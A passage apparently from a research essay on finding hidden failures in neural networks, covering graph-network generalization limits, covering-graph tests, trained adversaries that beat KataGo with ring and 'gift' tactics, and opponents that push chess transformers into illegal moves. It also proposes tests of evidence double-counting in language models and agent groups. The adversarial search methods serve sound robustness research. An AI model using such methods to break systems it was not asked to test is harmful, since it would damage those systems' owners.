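| OGBG-MOLHIV | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

The newer limits are closer to the measured differences on all four datasets. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that they are much tighter than limits based on another earlier distance, partly because they cover a narrower class of graphs. Vasileiou and colleagues also gave a version for networks in which each node averages its neighbours' messages. But all these limits apply to average error on graphs drawn from the same source as the training data, and a ring that occurs once in 10,000 regions hardly affects that average.

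A proof by Wittig and colleagues shows more precisely what is missing. For a new input x and a similar training input y, the network's error on x is at most the sum of

- the difference between the network's outputs on x and y
- the network's error on y
- the difference between the correct answers for x and y

A small distance between unrolled trees limits only the first term. If y is two separate rings of six and x is a ring of twelve, the first term is 0 and the second can be 0, but the third is 6. The proof therefore also assumes that the correct answer changes little between nearby inputs, which is false for the totals of these rings.

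Li, Koutra and Yan (2023), in *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, also criticized d-patterns because they cannot distinguish rings of different lengths if the nodes carry no data. They gave six networks information about cycles, trained them on small graphs and tested them on larger ones from five biological datasets. The average F1 score on the large graphs, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 3.8 to 8.4 points, depending on the network. A plain attention mechanism, used for comparison, changed the score by between −4.0 and +2.0 points.

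We can also add the missing information to the distance itself. In *Graph Representational Learning*, Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) attach data to each node, such as the number of short cycles through it, before calculating the tree mover's distance. If the data are cycle lengths, the distance between a ring of twelve nodes and two rings of six is no longer 0.

In one experiment, researchers labelled 3,000 random graphs by whether each had more three- and four-node cycles than the median. All the networks were more than 99% accurate in training.

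| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard message passing | 84.9% |
| With counts of three-node cycles | 86.6% |
| With counts of three- and four-node cycles | 97.9% |
| With counts of cycles up to seven nodes | 96.6% |
| Three more expressive general designs | 84.5% to 86.2% |

The general designs can tell more graphs apart than the others, but this did not help them learn the right rule. The best network received exactly the information that the labels depended on. On real datasets, Maskey and colleagues found that accuracy fell as test graphs got further from the training data. But they note that we often don't know which distance is relevant to a task, and that computing it can take a lot of computation. To choose a distance for a search, we need a theory about which feature the network misses.

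### Joining copies of a graph

A more direct test uses inputs that message passing cannot distinguish. We start with a graph that contains a cycle and make two copies of it. We choose an edge on the cycle, between nodes u and v, and remove it from both copies. Then we join u in the first copy to v in the second, and u in the second copy to v in the first. The result is called a covering graph of the original.

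Every node in the covering graph has the same kinds of neighbours as in the original graph, so its unrolled tree is unchanged. A ring of six becomes a ring of twelve, and a triangle becomes a ring of six. Cutting the same edge in two copies of a tree and swapping the ends produces only two separate copies of that tree, because the cut splits each copy into two parts. So the swap produces a new connected graph only if the original contains a cycle.

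An anonymous network must give identical outputs at matching nodes. If the correct answers at those nodes differ, we know without running the network that it must get at least one wrong. The test is more informative when nodes have identifiers or random numbers, because the network could then learn to tell the two graphs apart. If its outputs still match on many pairs of graphs, it is probably not using the extra information to detect cycles. We should compare the outputs node by node, because a network that adds up all its nodes could distinguish the graphs by size alone.

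Covering graphs are harder to use with convolutional networks. A ring on a grid makes one full turn before it closes, so its covering graph would have to go round the same cells twice in the same directions, which is impossible on a flat grid. A longer ring would have corners in different places, so the network might distinguish the two rings by their shape. Closed and open rings are therefore the better test for Go programs and the invented network.

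One proposal is to routinely test trained networks on pairs consisting of a graph and one of its covering graphs. This would take little effort, because a program can construct the pairs without labels or training data, but it would find only failures caused by confusing a graph with its covering graphs.

### Searching without a theory

We could also search for errors without guessing their cause. Testing random inputs is simple but inefficient when failures are rare. In the invented example, we would need about 30,000 random regions for a 95% chance of including at least one ring. A program that changed one cell at a time to increase the network's error would also have little to guide it, because a ring with one cell missing causes no error under the running-totals rule. The full error appears when the last cell closes the ring.

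An automatic search for mistakes can work very well when the network's outputs show it getting closer to one. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each to continue chess games written as lists of moves. An automatic opponent, playing only legal moves, then tried to make each model play an illegal one. The table shows how often the opponent succeeded against models trained on random games in the standard way.

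| How the opponent chose its moves | 500,000 training games | 2 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely legal move | 41.9% | 40.8% | 17.2% |
| At random | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| The model's least likely legal move | 94.6% | 84.1% | 51.6% |
| The move that most raised the probability of an illegal reply | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% |

Models trained on more games made fewer mistakes in games that followed their own predictions, but the targeted search still almost always succeeded. The search required access to the models' probabilities and a program that implements the rules and can check every reply, but it didn't require a theory of how the models represent the board.

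In Go, no simple program can determine whether a strong network has misjudged a position, so researchers trained an opponent that learned from the results of its games. This method can find mistakes nobody has imagined, but it takes much more computing than testing a few pairs of positions. The first ring attack on KataGo took about 14% as much computing as training the target network.

A trained opponent may also miss weaknesses, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. In the nine-round contest between KataGo and ring-building adversaries, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the networks they had trained to beat, but the final adversary beat all three of those networks. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three networks had probably been no more robust than the final network, and that the adversaries had got stuck during training.

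Even a successful adversary usually finds only one weakness, because once it is winning, its training gives little reward for finding others. Its wins also don't explain why the attack works, so researchers needed the pairs of closed and broken rings to show that the ring itself mattered. A trained adversary can find the first example, and a theory can then suggest related positions that the adversary's training didn't reward it for trying.

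### The gift weakness

A search for cycles would miss KataGo's "gift" weakness, in which it gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Tseng and colleagues found this mistake, which is only a few moves long, by training an adversary against the December 2023 network. They started from an early adversary that did not use rings, and training it took only 6% as much compute as training the network.

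The adversary first lets one of its groups become almost dead, with only one secure eye. After KataGo's gift, the rule against repeating a board position gives the adversary the extra move it needs to complete a second eye. By move 24 of one sample game on the project page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It made this mistake at moves 344 and 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

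KataGo's inputs mark the moves that the repetition rule forbids, so the network had some of the information it needed. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The repeated position is a kind of loop, but it is in the game's history rather than in a group of stones, so a program that opened and closed rings on the board would never vary whether a position repeats.

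The same general procedure could still have found the weakness, starting from a different guess. Wu estimates that the choice of repetition rule doesn't matter in more than 99.9% of positions, so a network could do well by ignoring it. The obvious minimal pair is the same position under two repetition rules. Wu ran this comparison after the attack and found that the network's predictions did not change in these positions, even though the correct result did. Wu's best guess is that the network had learned to treat the shape as harmless because it usually is.

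More search makes the mistake less likely. Pelrine, who had reproduced the ring attacks by hand, repeated the gift attack only when KataGo examined one position per move. Several attempts at 256 and 512 positions per move failed because KataGo did not offer the gift. The adversary still won most of its games at 512, so it must have been setting up the board in a way Pelrine could not copy.

### Language models

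The procedure is harder to apply to language models because we seldom know which graph to examine. In a Go program, information that passes between neighbours has to follow the grid, but in a transformer, each token can draw on any earlier one, and the strength of these connections changes with every input. A loop described in a text, such as three reports that cite each other, does not necessarily produce a loop inside the network.

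In models where each word can attend only to earlier words, information within a single pass moves only from earlier words to later ones. The same evidence can still reach a later word by several routes, so the model can still double-count it. Loops can also form when a model takes its own earlier answers as input, or when several models exchange messages. The expressivity bound on anonymous nodes usually doesn't apply, because the model has access to word order and can use names to tell nodes apart. So if a model double-counts evidence, there may well be other weights that would avoid the error.

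It is also hard to tell from a model's internal values which algorithm it uses. Balogh and Jelasity trained simple readouts to recover the positions of chess pieces from models' internal states. If the models relied on this recovered board to choose moves, confusing the readout should have led to illegal moves. Against the standard model trained on ten million random games, an opponent that tried to confuse the readout caused an illegal move in 54.1% of games, while one that played random moves did so in 67.3%. The researchers concluded that in most of their models the recovered board had no causal effect on the next move. A readout that found running totals, or a count of independent sources, could be just as misleading.

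We can still test the outputs when the text specifies the graph. Suppose two explanations are equally likely at first, and Ann makes a measurement that favours one of them by 3:1. Ben relays Ann's result, and Carl relays Ben's report. A second version adds that Ann cites Carl's report as confirmation. Both versions contain only one measurement, so the favoured explanation should have a probability of 75% in both.

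| Version | Independent measurements | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ann measures, Ben and Carl repeat | 1 | 75% |
| The same, and Ann cites Carl | 1 | 75% |
| Ann and Carl each measure, Ben repeats Ann | 2 | 90% |

A model that treated all three reports as independent would give odds of 27:1, or 96%, in the first two versions. That would be double counting, but we could not attribute it to the loop unless the error appeared or grew only when Ann cites Carl. The third version checks that the model responds to new evidence, since a model that always answered 75% would pass the other two.

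Groups of AI agents would be easier to study, because we can record which agent sends messages to which. We could give one agent the measurement, connect the agents in a ring, and record each agent's stated probability after every round. Then we would repeat the test with one connection removed, which turns the ring into a line. If the agents pass evidence on without its source, their confidence should keep rising in the ring but level off in the line. If each message also names the original measurement, the agents can recognise it when it returns, and they should reach the same answer in the ring as in the line.
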